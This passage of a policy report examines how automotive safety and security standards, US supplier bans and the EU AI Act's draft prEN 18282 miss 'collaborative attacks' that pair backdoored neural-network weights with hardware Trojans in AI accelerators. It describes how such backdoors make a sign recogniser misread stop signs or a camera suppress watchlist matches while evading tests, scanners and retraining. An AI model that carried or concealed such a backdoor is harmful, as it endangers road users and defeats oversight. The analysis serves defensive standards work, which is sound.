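Part 9 of ISO 26262 requires engineers to check whether parts treated as independent share a possible cause of failure, such as a power supply or a flaw in a common design. An analyst could reasonably add a shared supplier to the list, and using accelerators from two suppliers would be a good response. But engineers use this analysis to find accidental links, and an attacker can deliberately link two parts that have nothing in common except a trigger.

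Diagnostic coverage has a similar weakness, because engineers estimate it for a list of typical faults. Error-correcting memory can count as 99% coverage because random bit flips rarely hit the same word twice. GPUThor showed that an attacker can cause enough flips to repeatedly put two in the same word. A Trojan that adds 10 to a class score isn't on the list, and the chip's own diagnostics probably wouldn't detect it.

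Even the ASIL may be too low. ISO 26262 lowers the ASIL of a hazard that matters only in rare situations. If a failure would be fatal and uncontrollable but the car spends less than 1% of its driving time in the relevant situation, the ASIL drops from D to B. This makes sense for a fault that could occur at any moment, but an attacker can wait for the situation or choose a trigger that occurs only in it.

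A component's record on the road is equally poor evidence, because a dormant Trojan would not show up in it. The scope of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* (2026), a draft for the next edition, still includes the "proven in use" argument, which lets a manufacturer support a safety claim with that record.

A Trojan can fairly be treated as a systematic fault under ISO 26262, since it comes from the design or manufacture and acts the same way every time. The standard sets no failure rate for systematic faults, so the objections to the arithmetic would no longer apply, and its rules for reviews and tests would cover Trojans. But those rules work because honest mistakes aren't hidden from tests, and a Trojan can be, as the picture counter in FINN-Tro was.

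### What ISO/PAS 8800 covers

A publicly available specification (PAS) is quicker to produce and less settled than a full standard. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) is 172 pages long. The following account relies on its scope, introduction and contents list, which ISO publishes for free.

The specification addresses unsafe behaviour caused by output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors in a vehicle's AI. An output insufficiency is a wrong or inadequate answer from a system that has not malfunctioned, such as a network that misses a pedestrian in an unusual coat. ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats from its scope, whereas the specification's published scope neither excludes nor includes them, and no heading in its contents list mentions security. The specification leaves hazard analysis to the people responsible for the whole vehicle,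 and it gives no specific guidance on software tools that use AI.

Four of its clauses bear on collaborative attacks.

ISO considers detailed requirements impossible because uses of AI vary so widely and the technology changes so quickly, so the specification concentrates on helping each project build its own assurance argument. Clause 8 covers the argument's context, the categories of evidence, the balance between numerical targets and qualitative reasoning, and how to evaluate the result. An annex gives an example structure. A project's argument could include the claim that a particular compiled model gives the right answers on a particular chip, supported by a reference execution. An assessor could ask for such a claim without waiting for a new standard, but a supplier could reply that the published scope doesn't mention sabotage.

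**Safety analysis (clause 13).** The introduction describes this analysis as "focused on insufficiencies". Part of the clause covers analysis based on test results, which can't reveal a Trojan that stayed dormant during the tests. An annex with an example of STPA looks more promising. STPA starts with an unsafe action, such as failing to brake at a stop sign, and works back to its possible causes. The method allows an analyst to include a dishonest supplier among them.

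**Measures in operation (clause 14).** Manufacturers have to plan how they will collect data from the road, evaluate new risks and periodically review the assurance argument. This data could provide the first evidence of an attack, but engineers could misdiagnose it. A misread stop sign looks like a gap in the training data, and the obvious remedy is to collect more stop signs, retrain the network and install it again. Clause 14 covers this cycle, but Warnecke and colleagues' backdoor mostly survived 20 rounds of retraining. The engineers might record the problem as solved only because nobody had put a patch on a sign since. Replaying the original picture on the same car before retraining would help them avoid this mistake.

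**Confidence in frameworks and tools (clause 15).** This clause covers the frameworks used to develop AI models and other tools used in the safety work. ISO 26262 already has a method for ordinary software tools. Engineers ask whether a faulty tool could introduce an error or fail to detect one, and how likely they would be to notice. The more a project depends on the tool, the more evidence they need that it works. The method helps against bugs and encourages manufacturers to record exact versions. It protects less against a supplier who tampers with the toolchain for one customer, because other customers' good results are weak evidence about that copy. Compiler backdoors are a different problem because they work with an unmodified compiler that engineers are right to trust.

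### The drafts of 2026

ISO's members have been voting on a draft of the third edition of ISO 26262 since October. ISO/TS 5083 covers automated driving systems, and ISO/IEC TS 22440 covers AI in safety functions in any industry.

| Document | Latest step | Deliberate attacks in the published scope |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262, third edition, Parts 5 and 8 | 12-week ballot opened on 14 October 2026 | No mention |
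| ISO 26262, third edition, Part 11 | Comments on a working draft closed on 3 March 2026 | No mention |
| ISO 8800, Parts 1 and 2 | Projects registered on 7 October 2026 | No mention |
| ISO/TS 5083, revision | Project registered on 1 December 2025 | "Cybersecurity considerations" |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440, Part 3 | Committee vote closed on 11 April 2026 | General considerations on security threats |

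ISO's hardware draft, *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 5* (2026), still addresses hazards from malfunctioning electronics and evaluates random hardware failures. It applies to ASICs and FPGAs, so its scope includes accelerators, but it has no category for deliberately altered circuits. The new edition will exempt systems already in production or under development when it appears, but not later alterations to them.

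The ballot should end on 6 January 2027. Schoitsch (2022), in *Deliverable Report on Ethics and Environmental Requirements*, explains that national committees can submit comments at this stage, but only editorial ones on the final draft. Anyone who wants the third edition to cover malicious faults may therefore have about a month left to persuade a national committee. There is little sign of a campaign for this. Omnex, a training firm, lists gaps for the ISO 26262 committees to address in its *Automotive Standards Update* (2026), including the validation of neural networks and confusion between driver and car, but does not mention sabotage. Omnex expected the current ballot in late 2027 and publication in the second quarter of 2028, so the new edition could arrive earlier than it predicted.

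Advice on hardware Trojans would naturally belong in Part 11, which applies ISO 26262 to semiconductors. Part 11 is at an earlier stage, and ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 11* (2026) will contain only interpretations of the other parts, not requirements.

ISO is also turning the AI specification into a series of full standards. According to the scope of *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* (2026), the series will address unsafe behaviour "due to AI errors". Part 1 will also define the terms. A wrong answer from an altered chip will count as an AI error if the committee defines the term by effect, but it may not if the committee defines it by cause. The project is new enough that the definition is still open.

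ISO/TS 5083, *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2025), comes closest to dealing with attacks. It includes a passage on cybersecurity monitoring related to the safety of automated driving, and its foreword lists "connections to cybersecurity concerns" among the main changes from an earlier report. PlaxidityX, which sells cybersecurity products to car makers, goes further in *New ISO/TS 5083 Safety Standard Highlights Linkage between Cybersecurity and Functional Safety* and describes security risk assessment as a mandatory part of the safety process. This is probably an overstatement, because ISO/TS 5083 is a technical specification, and ISO's scope for the planned revision refers only to guidance and says that the text "outlines" cybersecurity considerations.

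The annex on AI may have become narrower during drafting. Slides by Simkin (2021) give its title as "Safety and cybersecurity for AI", but the published title mentions only safety. The committee may have moved the security material elsewhere or dropped it, but the change of title alone doesn't show which.

ISO/IEC TS 22440 began as a single document of requirements and guidance, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Requirements*, whose scope included general considerations on how security threats can affect the safety of an AI system. ISO and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, deleted that project in May 2024 and split the work into three parts. The sentence on security threats now appears in the proposals for Part 2, which gives guidance, and for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* (2026), which gives examples.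 Part 1 contains the requirements, and its abstract, in *Artificial intelligence* (2025) from the German standards body DIN, does not include the sentence. A manufacturer could therefore probably meet the requirements without considering an attack, though the text of Part 1 may be broader than its abstract.

The report that preceded TS 22440 covers malicious inputs and hardware problems separately, so a collaborative attack such as HAMLOCK, which combines a malicious input with altered hardware, can easily be overlooked. In the Indian edition, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), one section deals with malicious inputs, the next with AI hardware issues, and a later chapter with random hardware failures.

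### The case for keeping safety and security apart

There are good reasons to keep safety and security standards separate. Failure rates and diagnostic coverage work well for parts that wear out, but adding attackers to the calculation would produce a number that nobody could justify. Security engineers ask who could carry out an attack and what access they would need, which calls for different training and evidence. Their conclusions also become outdated sooner. A memory chip's random failure rate changes little from year to year, but GPUThor made the advice on error correction obsolete in about a year.

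Separate committees also avoid writing conflicting rules on the same subject. ISO has different working groups for functional safety, cybersecurity, automated driving and AI, and Schoitsch reports that avoiding duplication and contradiction was a main concern. A harmonisation task force links the cybersecurity work across several of the groups. Although the safety standards leave a gap on attacks against AI, ISO and the IEC are about to publish a standard on them, *Cybersecurity — Artificial intelligence (AI) — Addressing security threats and compromises to AI systems* (2026), which covers threats such as poisoned training data.

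On this view, the two disciplines should keep their own methods and exchange results. According to Automotive IQ's *Keeping up with design*, the current edition of ISO 26262 already requires effective communication between functional safety and related disciplines, a change aimed mainly at cybersecurity.

The argument is convincing about methods but weak on communication, because requiring the two teams to communicate doesn't settle what they must tell each other. For a collaborative attack, the safety team needs to know that the accelerator may give a wrong answer of the attacker's choosing on images the attacker selects, even though the chip passes every diagnostic. It can then work out whether the map, the other sensors or a second accelerator would prevent a crash, without estimating how likely the attack is. In return, it can tell the security team which wrong answers would be most dangerous,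 so that supplier checks start with the parts that produce them. But if the security team has assessed the model and the accelerator separately, each with its own supplier and list of threats, neither assessment will contain the warning the safety team needs.

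## Vehicle cybersecurity rules

UN Regulation No. 155 and the standard ISO/SAE 21434 address deliberate attacks on cars. The regulation is binding in the countries that apply it, where a manufacturer must show that it manages cybersecurity properly before it can get a new vehicle type approved. The voluntary standard describes how engineers can do the work. Both are broad enough to cover an altered AI accelerator, but the usual way of scoring risks gives such an attack a low priority.

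### UN Regulation 155

Japan, South Korea and the EU require type approval, meaning an authority must approve a design before the manufacturer can sell cars built to it. *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), requires the manufacturer to first get a certificate for its cybersecurity management system, which covers the processes it uses to find, assess and reduce risks from the development of a vehicle type until the last vehicle of that type leaves the road. The certificate lasts up to three years, and the authority can withdraw it earlier. For each vehicle type, the authority then checks the manufacturer's documents and tests a vehicle to see whether it has the protection the documents describe.

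The manufacturer must also manage risks from its suppliers, and collect and verify information from the supply chain. According to *Cyber Security and Software Updating* by the Vehicle Certification Agency, the British approval authority, only vehicle manufacturers can get this approval, so they have to pass the requirements on to their suppliers. The authority may see trade secrets in confidence if it needs them for its checks, but the regulation doesn't give the manufacturer a right to see a supplier's circuit design.

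The regulation doesn't mention AI, but its list of threats includes hardware or software "engineered to enable an attack". This description fits a hardware Trojan, so every manufacturer has to consider one. The only countermeasure listed for this threat is to follow best practices in hardware and software development, which helps little if the developer is the attacker. The list also covers software that somebody alters before an update, while the update process works correctly. The countermeasure for that threat is a secure update process, which the car in this example already has.

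Two other provisions are more useful. The risk assessment must cover both the parts and their interactions, and the manufacturer must find another countermeasure if the listed one isn't sufficient. An authority could use these provisions to ask whether anybody has tested the neural network on the actual chip, although it isn't required to. The *UN Regulation No. 155* page on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, lists proposals from early 2026 on vehicles that another company converts or completes, which gives one more party access to the car.

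### ISO/SAE 21434

Regulation 155 mentions ISO/SAE 21434 only in a footnote, as an example of what an authority's staff should know. The standard's final draft, *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021), covers electronic systems in series-production vehicles from the first concept to decommissioning, and doesn't prescribe any particular technology.

Under the standard's clause on suppliers, the customer checks that a supplier can do the work, includes security in its request for a quotation, and agrees with the supplier who is responsible for what. These steps help honest companies avoid gaps, but a dishonest supplier would sign the same agreement. The standard's definition of an attacker includes organisations, so an engineer can treat a supplier as an attacker.

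The standard doesn't mention AI in its scope, definitions or clause headings, but it covers chips indirectly. It allows suppliers to develop a component "out of context", before they know which vehicle it is for, and gives the example of a processing unit with assumed security requirements. Most accelerators fit this description. The chipmaker might assume that customers will run only trustworthy models, and the model provider might assume that the chip calculates correctly. Somebody has to check both assumptions for the finished car. The vehicle manufacturer is the obvious candidate, although it knows the least about the chip or the model.

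### Rating an altered accelerator

The standard's method for deciding which attacks matter is threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA). This example applies TARA to Warnecke and colleagues' attack on a traffic-sign recogniser.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Asset | The accelerator, which must calculate correctly |
| Damage scenario | The car drives through a stop sign and hits another vehicle |
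| Threat scenario | Altered weights inside the chip make it read the stop sign as a right-of-way sign |
| Attack path | An attacker alters the chip before delivery, obtains the model, loads altered weights into the chip and puts a patch on a sign |
| Impact | Severe, the highest of four levels, because people could die |

The engineer then rates how feasible the attack is. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023) explains that the four levels, from high to very low, depend on the effort the attack needs. The most detailed permitted method adds up scores for five factors, using values based on ISO/IEC 18045, a standard for evaluating the security of computer products. No Magic has built this calculation into its modelling software for engineers.

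The middle column shows the usual scale. The last column scores a group of outsiders who have to break into the supply chain.

| Factor | Usual points | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Time needed | Up to a day 0, a week 1, a month 4, six months 17, longer 19 | 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, several experts 8 | 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 | 11 |
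| Access (the "window of opportunity") | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 | 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, custom-made 7, several custom-made kinds 9 | 7 |
| Total | | 55 |

A score of up to 13 points means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. The attack scores 55 of a possible 57, so its feasibility is very low. In a commonly used risk matrix, severe impact and very low feasibility give a risk of 2 on a scale from 1 to 5. The standard's guidance on feasibility scores is not mandatory, so a manufacturer may use other values.

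The manufacturer can write down why it accepts a risk of 2 and do nothing more about it. The authority will probably not test for this risk either, because under Regulation 155 its own tests focus on risks that the manufacturer has rated as high.

### Why the score may be too low

The points measure the effort behind an attack but not the number of cars it reaches. If altering a chip design costs an attacker $10 million and the chip goes into 500,000 cars, the alteration costs $20 a car, probably less than breaking into a single one. The attacker would still have to load the altered weights, but an update could do that for the whole fleet, and a Trojan like HAMLOCK's doesn't need this step. The impact rating doesn't correct for this, because a crash that could kill one person is already "severe", and an attack on thousands of cars can't score higher.

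AI is also reducing the time and expertise that some attacks need. In *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), the AI company Anthropic reported that its model, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halves the key strength of HAWK, a candidate for a US digital-signature standard. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. The model took 60 hours, and its use cost about $100,000. This attack was mathematical and did not target a chip, but *CITADEL* showed that language models can also generate hardware Trojans.

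To show how much this could matter, we assume that AI cuts the time for the accelerator attack to a month and the team to one expert, although nobody has shown that it can. The table also includes a score for an attack by a dishonest supplier that makes both the chip and the toolchain and receives the customer's model.

| Factor | Outsiders | Outsiders with AI | Supplier | Supplier with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
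| Time needed | 19 | 4 | 17 | 4 |
| Expertise | 8 | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| Knowledge of the product | 11 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Access | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Equipment | 7 | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 55 | 38 | 30 | 15 |
| Feasibility | Very low | Very low | Very low | Medium |
| Risk (1 to 5) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The risk rises from 2 to 4 only when AI is combined with the supplier's position. AI alone doesn't change the outsiders' rating, because they still have to get into the supply chain.

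The last column depends heavily on the judgement that the supplier gets no points for knowledge of the product because it already has the information. Another assessor might give 11 points because the information is secret from everybody else, which would bring the total to 26, or "very low" again. Two competent engineers could therefore put the same attack at opposite ends of the manufacturer's list. An assessor should ask which attacker the manufacturer had in mind and whether it scored the supplier separately.

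In *PSP Framework*, Oberti, Sanchez and colleagues (2023) criticise the use of information technology feasibility models for cars on more general grounds. The scale seems better suited to assessing someone who attacks a finished product than someone who helped make it.

### The case for dealing with cheaper attacks first

There is also a good argument for the low rating. itemis' *Attack Feasibility*, from a company that sells software for these assessments, points out that attackers choose the easiest route rather than a random one. If a thief can open a car through a weak wireless key, or an intruder can reach the brakes through a badly protected internet connection, a manufacturer with a limited budget should fix those weaknesses first. Researchers also keep finding weaknesses of this kind. The sources for *Cross-Boundary Vulnerability Management for SDVs* (2026) include 2026 security notices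 about charging equipment and a motorcycle maker's firmware.

This argument is convincing as a rule for dividing security spending among attacks with the same purpose. Somebody who wants to steal a car or crash one particular car has no reason to alter a chip. But a state that wants a dormant fault in hundreds of thousands of cars can't get it by copying wireless keys, so the supply chain may be its easiest route. The weaknesses that are easier to exploit are also easier to repair after the sale, because a manufacturer can usually fix a software flaw with an update, whereas a Trojan in the silicon stays until somebody replaces the chip. A manufacturer that waits to defend against Trojans until such an attack becomes likely may by then have sold several years' worth of cars with the same accelerator chip.

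### The UN regulation on automated driving

UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported in June that WP.29, the UN forum for vehicle rules, had approved a regulation specifically for self-driving cars. As of early December, it is not yet in force. A formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives the participating countries six months to object. If no more than a fifth of them do, the regulation, UN Regulation No. 185, will take effect at the end of January 2027.

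Countries such as the United States and China take part through a parallel global technical regulation, and each decides whether to put it into national law.

Regulation 185 applies to systems that do all the driving under defined conditions, including those that can ask a driver to take over. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), written by lawyers before the vote, explains that the manufacturer must show in a safety case, a form of assurance argument, that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, a Japanese official who helped lead the drafting told WP.29 that the rules rely more on the safety case, safety management and on-road monitoring than on pass/fail tests.

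The security requirements appear to be limited. Inside Global Tech says that the systems must incorporate cybersecurity, but lists this as a technical requirement, not as a claim that the safety case must make. The *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, lists six main parts of the parallel regulation, none of which is about security. A manufacturer could therefore probably write a safety case that assumes the system is secure and cites approval under Regulation 155.

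An assessor has good reason not to accept a safety case that deals with adversarial patches only by citing the car's approval under Regulation 155. If a patch on a sign can send the car through a junction, the car isn't as safe as a careful human driver, whatever certificates its manufacturer holds. The approval may also rest on a threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA) that identified this attack but gave it a risk value of 2 and left it untreated.

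Reporting rules may become stricter. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes a proposal to make manufacturers report any cybersecurity threat to a safety-relevant control unit. The earlier wording covered only units that an attacker had already compromised. Under the proposal, a manufacturer that found a suspicious circuit in its accelerator would have to report it even if no attacker had used it.

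Officials are already discussing the next version. The documents that GlobalAutoRegs lists for October 2026 include several proposals that would affect collaborative attacks:

- Britain is considering separate approval for automated driving systems, so that a supplier could get one approved without the rest of the car. An independent auditor would then examine the supplier directly, but the British paper warns that companies might withhold information and that legal responsibility could become unclear. It suggests still validating the system in vehicles.
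- The Netherlands proposes a management system for AI, alongside the existing ones for safety, cybersecurity and updates. It would cover training data, model development and changes to the model. One of its aims is to avoid a new approval for every model update, which would save a great deal of work but would also mean that no authority looked at an altered model before it reached the cars.
- Japan wants to discuss systems in which a single AI model does everything from recognising objects to deciding how to drive. It notes that investigators may find it hard to establish the cause of an accident in such a car, and a hidden backdoor would make this harder still.

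Another British paper points out that some requirements in Regulation 185 have no matching provision for assessing them. Until officials fix this, two authorities could check the same requirement quite differently, or one might not check it at all.

### The US ban on Chinese and Russian suppliers

The United States excludes certain suppliers altogether. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote the rule to stop China and Russia from collecting data through connected cars or controlling them remotely. It took effect on 17 March 2025, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Issues Final Rule to Address Connected Vehicle National Security Concerns*, though the bans themselves start later. BIS gives these dates:

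| Start | What the rule bans |
|---|---|
| Model year 2027 | Cars with communication or automated-driving software from companies with close enough links to China or Russia |
| Model year 2027 | New connected cars from manufacturers with such links, even if they build the cars in the United States |
| Model year 2030, or 1 January 2029 for parts without a model year | Imports of communication hardware from companies with such links |

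Manufacturers and importers must declare compliance every year, according to a second BIS page. This is difficult because suppliers often refuse to share their source code. Jacobs, in *US bans Chinese software from connected cars, triggering a major industry overhaul*, describes manufacturers trying to trace code through several layers of suppliers.

The government has since made some exceptions. Software could stay in use if a non-Chinese company took ownership of it before 17 March 2026, and Jacobs reports that this led to a wave of sales and restructuring. In June 2026, Ford asked for permission to keep importing its Chinese-built Lincoln Nautilus, according to AsiaOne's *US connected-car rule prompts Ford, other automakers to seek licenses* (2026).

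On 18 June, BIS also created a "Trusted Supplier" programme. Suppliers of banned products can now apply for approval themselves, and car makers can use an approved product without a permit of their own (Mondaq, *BIS Issues New General Authorization 3, Creating A “Trusted Supplier” Program*). But members of Congress want tighter rules. Yu (2026), in *US connected-car crackdown widens from Chinese tech to ownership ties*, describes a proposed law with ownership thresholds that could affect even manufacturers based outside China.

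The present rule doesn't treat all Chinese-owned companies alike. The Chinese company Geely owns both Polestar and Volvo, but from model year 2027 Polestar can't sell its cars in the United States and Volvo can. Power Progress' *Off-highway machines could fall foul of Connected Vehicle Rule* (2026) concludes that the government looks at how each brand develops and manages its software. These practices are a better guide to security than ownership alone, but checking them takes much more work.

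### What a supplier ban catches and misses

A ban can remove a supplier that a hostile government could order to plant a backdoor, without anyone having to find the backdoor. This is an advantage because the available tests are poor at detecting dormant Trojans. The rule also forces manufacturers to find out who wrote the software in their cars, which many apparently didn't know.

However, the rule doesn't cover all the hardware that a collaborative attack could use. According to Mondaq, it covers hardware only for radio communication above 450 MHz, such as mobile, Wi-Fi and Bluetooth modules. For automated driving, it covers only software. An accelerator used to recognise road signs doesn't communicate by radio, so a manufacturer could apparently buy one from a company that is barred from supplying the program running on it.

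| Source of the fault | Does the rule exclude it? |
|---|---|
| Driving software from a Chinese-controlled company | Yes, from model year 2027, unless BIS allows it |
| A mobile modem from the same company | Yes, from model year 2030, unless BIS allows it |
| An accelerator from the same company, without radio functions | Apparently not |
| Chinese code that changed owners before 17 March 2026 | No |
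| A dishonest engineer at an American or European supplier | No |
| A toolchain that runs only on the developer's computers | Probably not |

The fourth row shows the weakness of judging a product by its owner. If a programmer hid a backdoor in the code in 2024, it is still there after the sale. The new owner can at least inspect the code and control later updates. This ends the original company's access but doesn't remove anything it left behind.

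Extending the rule to accelerators would close one gap, but origin is also hard to establish for chips. Jacobs writes that verifying where chips come from is easy. That may be true of the company named on the package, but the origin of the licensed circuit blocks inside is harder to verify.

The Trusted Supplier programme comes closest to examining the product itself. Applicants must describe their controls over the hardware or software and how they reduce the risk, and BIS can impose further conditions. But only suppliers of otherwise banned products need to apply. An American company that makes both an accelerator and its toolchain has the access that a collaborative attack requires, and the rule does not require the company to show that these products are free of tampering.

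## Rules for surveillance systems

The most detailed rules for surveillance systems come from the European Union's AI Act. European standards bodies are writing a standard to support the Act's article on cybersecurity. The draft covers altered models in some detail but leaves most of the chip's security to other standards. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers the chip as a product, and the United States and Britain restrict cameras from certain Chinese makers. None of these rules clearly requires anyone to test the model and the chip together.

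### Which systems the AI Act covers

The AI Act has its strictest requirements for systems it classifies as high-risk, and its Annex III lists the uses that qualify as high-risk. The most important entry for surveillance is biometrics. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, names three types of biometric system. Remote biometric identification compares people's faces or other features with a database, usually from a distance and without their involvement, as a watchlist camera at a railway station does. Biometric categorisation sorts people into groups by such features, and emotion recognition tries to infer what they feel.

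Annex III also covers law enforcement, migration and critical infrastructure, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), so a surveillance system can be high-risk even if it doesn't recognise faces. But a door camera like the one in the Hu-Fu scenario may not count as remote identification, because employees walk up to it to be recognised.

The Act bans some uses, including emotion recognition at work and in schools, with limited exceptions, and most live face recognition by police in public places. It doesn't bind British police, so it wouldn't apply to London's face-recognition vans.

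Cars are also, for most purposes, not directly subject to the AI Act. According to the amending regulation, the same is true of other products under certain sector laws, which include vehicle type approval. Those laws are supposed to adopt matching requirements, including for cybersecurity, "in due course". Until they do, a car maker has to follow the vehicle rules, even if its cars use the same accelerator as a station camera whose maker has to follow the AI Act.

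### What Article 15 requires

Paragraph 5 of the European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting system weaknesses. Security measures must suit the circumstances and the risks. Where appropriate, they must address five AI-specific problems: data poisoning, model poisoning, inputs designed to cause mistakes, attacks on confidentiality, and model flaws.

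The first sentence refers to the whole system, so it is broad enough to cover an altered chip. The five examples are all about data and models. A company could therefore address every example and still overlook the accelerator, although the list doesn't limit the general duty.

It is less clear whether a dishonest supplier is an unauthorised third party. A chipmaker probably is, because it has permission to make the chip but not to add a Trojan. The description fits badly if the attacker is the company that sells the finished system under its own name.

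The article also requires companies to state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but a dormant backdoor hardly changes that figure. Companies must make the system as resilient as possible to faults, and the article mentions technical redundancy as one way to do this. A camera maker could cite this provision to justify a second accelerator, but the article doesn't require one.

### The new timetable

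The requirements for Annex III systems were due to apply from August 2026. The EU postponed them by 16 months, mainly because the standards and the national authorities weren't ready.

| System | When Article 15 applies |
|---|---|
| New biometric and other Annex III systems | 2 December 2027 |
| AI safety components in products such as lifts and medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | Compliance by 2 August 2030 |
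| Other older high-risk systems | Only after a significant change in design |

As Legal 500 points out, these dates are fixed, so they will stay the same even if the standards are late again.

The exemption in the last row could leave out many cameras. If a shopping centre installs a face-recognition system in November 2027 and never changes its design significantly, Article 15 may never apply to that system. According to Legal 500, officials will judge design changes by type and model, which suggests that a manufacturer could keep selling an unchanged model after the deadline. The exemption reasonably spares owners the cost of replacing working equipment, but a change of foundry may not count as a design change, even though it gives another company a chance to alter the chip.

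### The draft standard prEN 18282

Article 15 doesn't specify how to test a system or how much protection is enough. A technical standard is meant to fill in these details. Two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, sent out a draft, *prEN 18282*, for comment in May 2026. If the EU cites the finished standard in its Official Journal, a company that follows it will be legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers.

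The draft is organised around the five problems in Article 15. The right-hand column applies them to a station camera that looks for people on a watchlist.

| Problem | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | An attacker manipulates the data that the model learns from | Mislabelled photographs teach the model to confuse two people |
| Model poisoning | An attacker manipulates the weights, the structure, the training process or a ready-trained part | Somebody edits a few neurons to respond to a pattern |
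| Evasion | An attacker makes the system go wrong on particular inputs | A wanted man wears specially patterned glasses |
| Confidentiality attack | An attacker extracts secret information, such as training data or the model itself | A thief copies the weights from a stolen camera |
| Model flaw | The model has a weakness in its design or implementation | The model accepts poor matches when a picture is blurred |

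The draft has separate headings for measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control each problem. "Control" means limiting the consequences over time. For a poisoned model, prevention could mean accepting models only from a verified source, and detection could mean comparing the weights with a trusted copy. The operator could respond by switching off automatic matching and resolve the problem by installing a clean model. Officers could check each match before stopping anybody, to limit the damage from any attack that got through.

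The next clause, on testing, covers poisoning, adversarial inputs, confidentiality and ways of exploiting the model, as well as when to repeat the tests and what counts as a pass. The heading on repetition, "Life cycle triggers", could matter a great deal if installing the model on a new chip is a trigger, because the manufacturer would then have to test again when a collaborative attack first becomes possible.

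The free sample contains the introduction, the scope, the contents list and most of the definitions, but not the requirements in clauses 5 to 12, so this section describes those clauses from their headings. The German standards body, DIN (2026), sells the full draft from €149.80. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that in late November the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the European Commission for more openness about how such standards are developed.

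### What the draft leaves out

The introduction says the draft "focuses exclusively on AI-specific cybersecurity aspects". Conventional security for the computing infrastructure still applies, but the draft leaves it to other standards. The introduction does mention hardware as one source of risk for AI systems.

As with vehicle safety and security, separate standards let specialists keep their own methods and avoid contradictory rules. They work for an attack that affects only the model or only the infrastructure, if somebody applies both sets. They do not work for a collaborative attack.

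The draft is also meant for companies to use with other standards for the AI Act. A Luxembourg government list from Portail Qualité includes drafts on risk management, logging, transparency, human oversight and the accuracy of computer vision. Judging by their titles, none of these drafts is about chip security.

Because some methods are immature or unavailable, the draft lets a company that can't reasonably use a particular technique use another and justify the choice in its technical documents. This flexibility is sensible in a young field. But a camera maker that can't inspect its accelerator might write a convincing justification and still leave the chip unchecked.

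### No published result from the enquiry

National bodies collected comments on the draft over the summer. The German enquiry ran until 15 July and the Lithuanian one until 14 July. The Lithuanian enquiry's page, CEN's *prEN 18282* (2026), shows no comments.

As of early December, CEN and CENELEC do not appear to have published the overall result. The draft's catalogue entry still lists it at the enquiry stage, with publication planned for 12 January 2027. EN 18286, on quality management, is the only AI Act standard known to have been approved so far. CEN and CENELEC approved it in June, according to their *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*.

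To speed up work on AI standards, CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted an emergency measure that allows publication after a successful enquiry without a final formal vote. When they skip the vote, they save the comments from the enquiry for the next version. If they use this procedure for prEN 18282, even a well-argued comment on hardware Trojans would not change the first edition.

The finished standard will probably matter in Britain too. The British standards body belongs to CEN and CENELEC, whose members normally have to adopt European standards unchanged. British buyers could then ask for compliance in their contracts, although the AI Act wouldn't require it.

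### A tampered camera under the draft

Suppose a supplier used HAMLOCK's method on the station camera. The supplier would alter three neurons to respond to a pattern on a cap, and add a circuit to the chip that suppresses any watchlist match when those neurons are active. Nobody has demonstrated HAMLOCK on face recognition.

| Clause of the draft | Altered model | Altered chip |
|---|---|---|
| 6.3, assets | Included | Possibly included |
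| 10.2, measures against model poisoning | Covered | Probably not covered |
| 11.4, poisoning tests | Covered, but the model alone gives the right answers | Covered only if the test uses the camera's own chip |
| 11.5, adversarial tests | Covered, but the model alone gives the right answers | Covered only if the test uses the camera's own chip |
| 11.8, composite and red-team tests | Could be covered | Could be covered |

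The definition of model poisoning fits the part of the attack carried out in the model well, since it includes manipulating the weights and mentions backdoors. But a tester without the original model file would have to rely on scanners, which did badly against HAMLOCK in Amgain and colleagues' tests.

One argument for including the chip comes from the definition of "inference component" as the part of an AI system that executes a trained model, which is what an accelerator does. But the manufacturer could reply that the chip belongs to the computing infrastructure, which is out of scope, and the definition doesn't settle the question.

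The other argument comes from the definition of evasion as altering the correct behaviour of an AI *system* on specific inputs. A cap that makes the tampered camera miss a wanted man fits this wording. The scope, however, describes inputs that cause the *model* to make a mistake. With HAMLOCK, the model makes no mistake, and the chip changes the model's answer afterwards. An assessor who followed the definition would test the finished camera, while one who followed the scope could test the model on an office computer and find nothing.

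The clause on confidentiality could help against other attacks. The attacker described by Warnecke and colleagues needs a copy of the model to calculate the replacement weights, so protecting the weights from theft makes that attack harder. This protection doesn't stop a supplier that receives the model legitimately.

### The clause on composite and red-team testing

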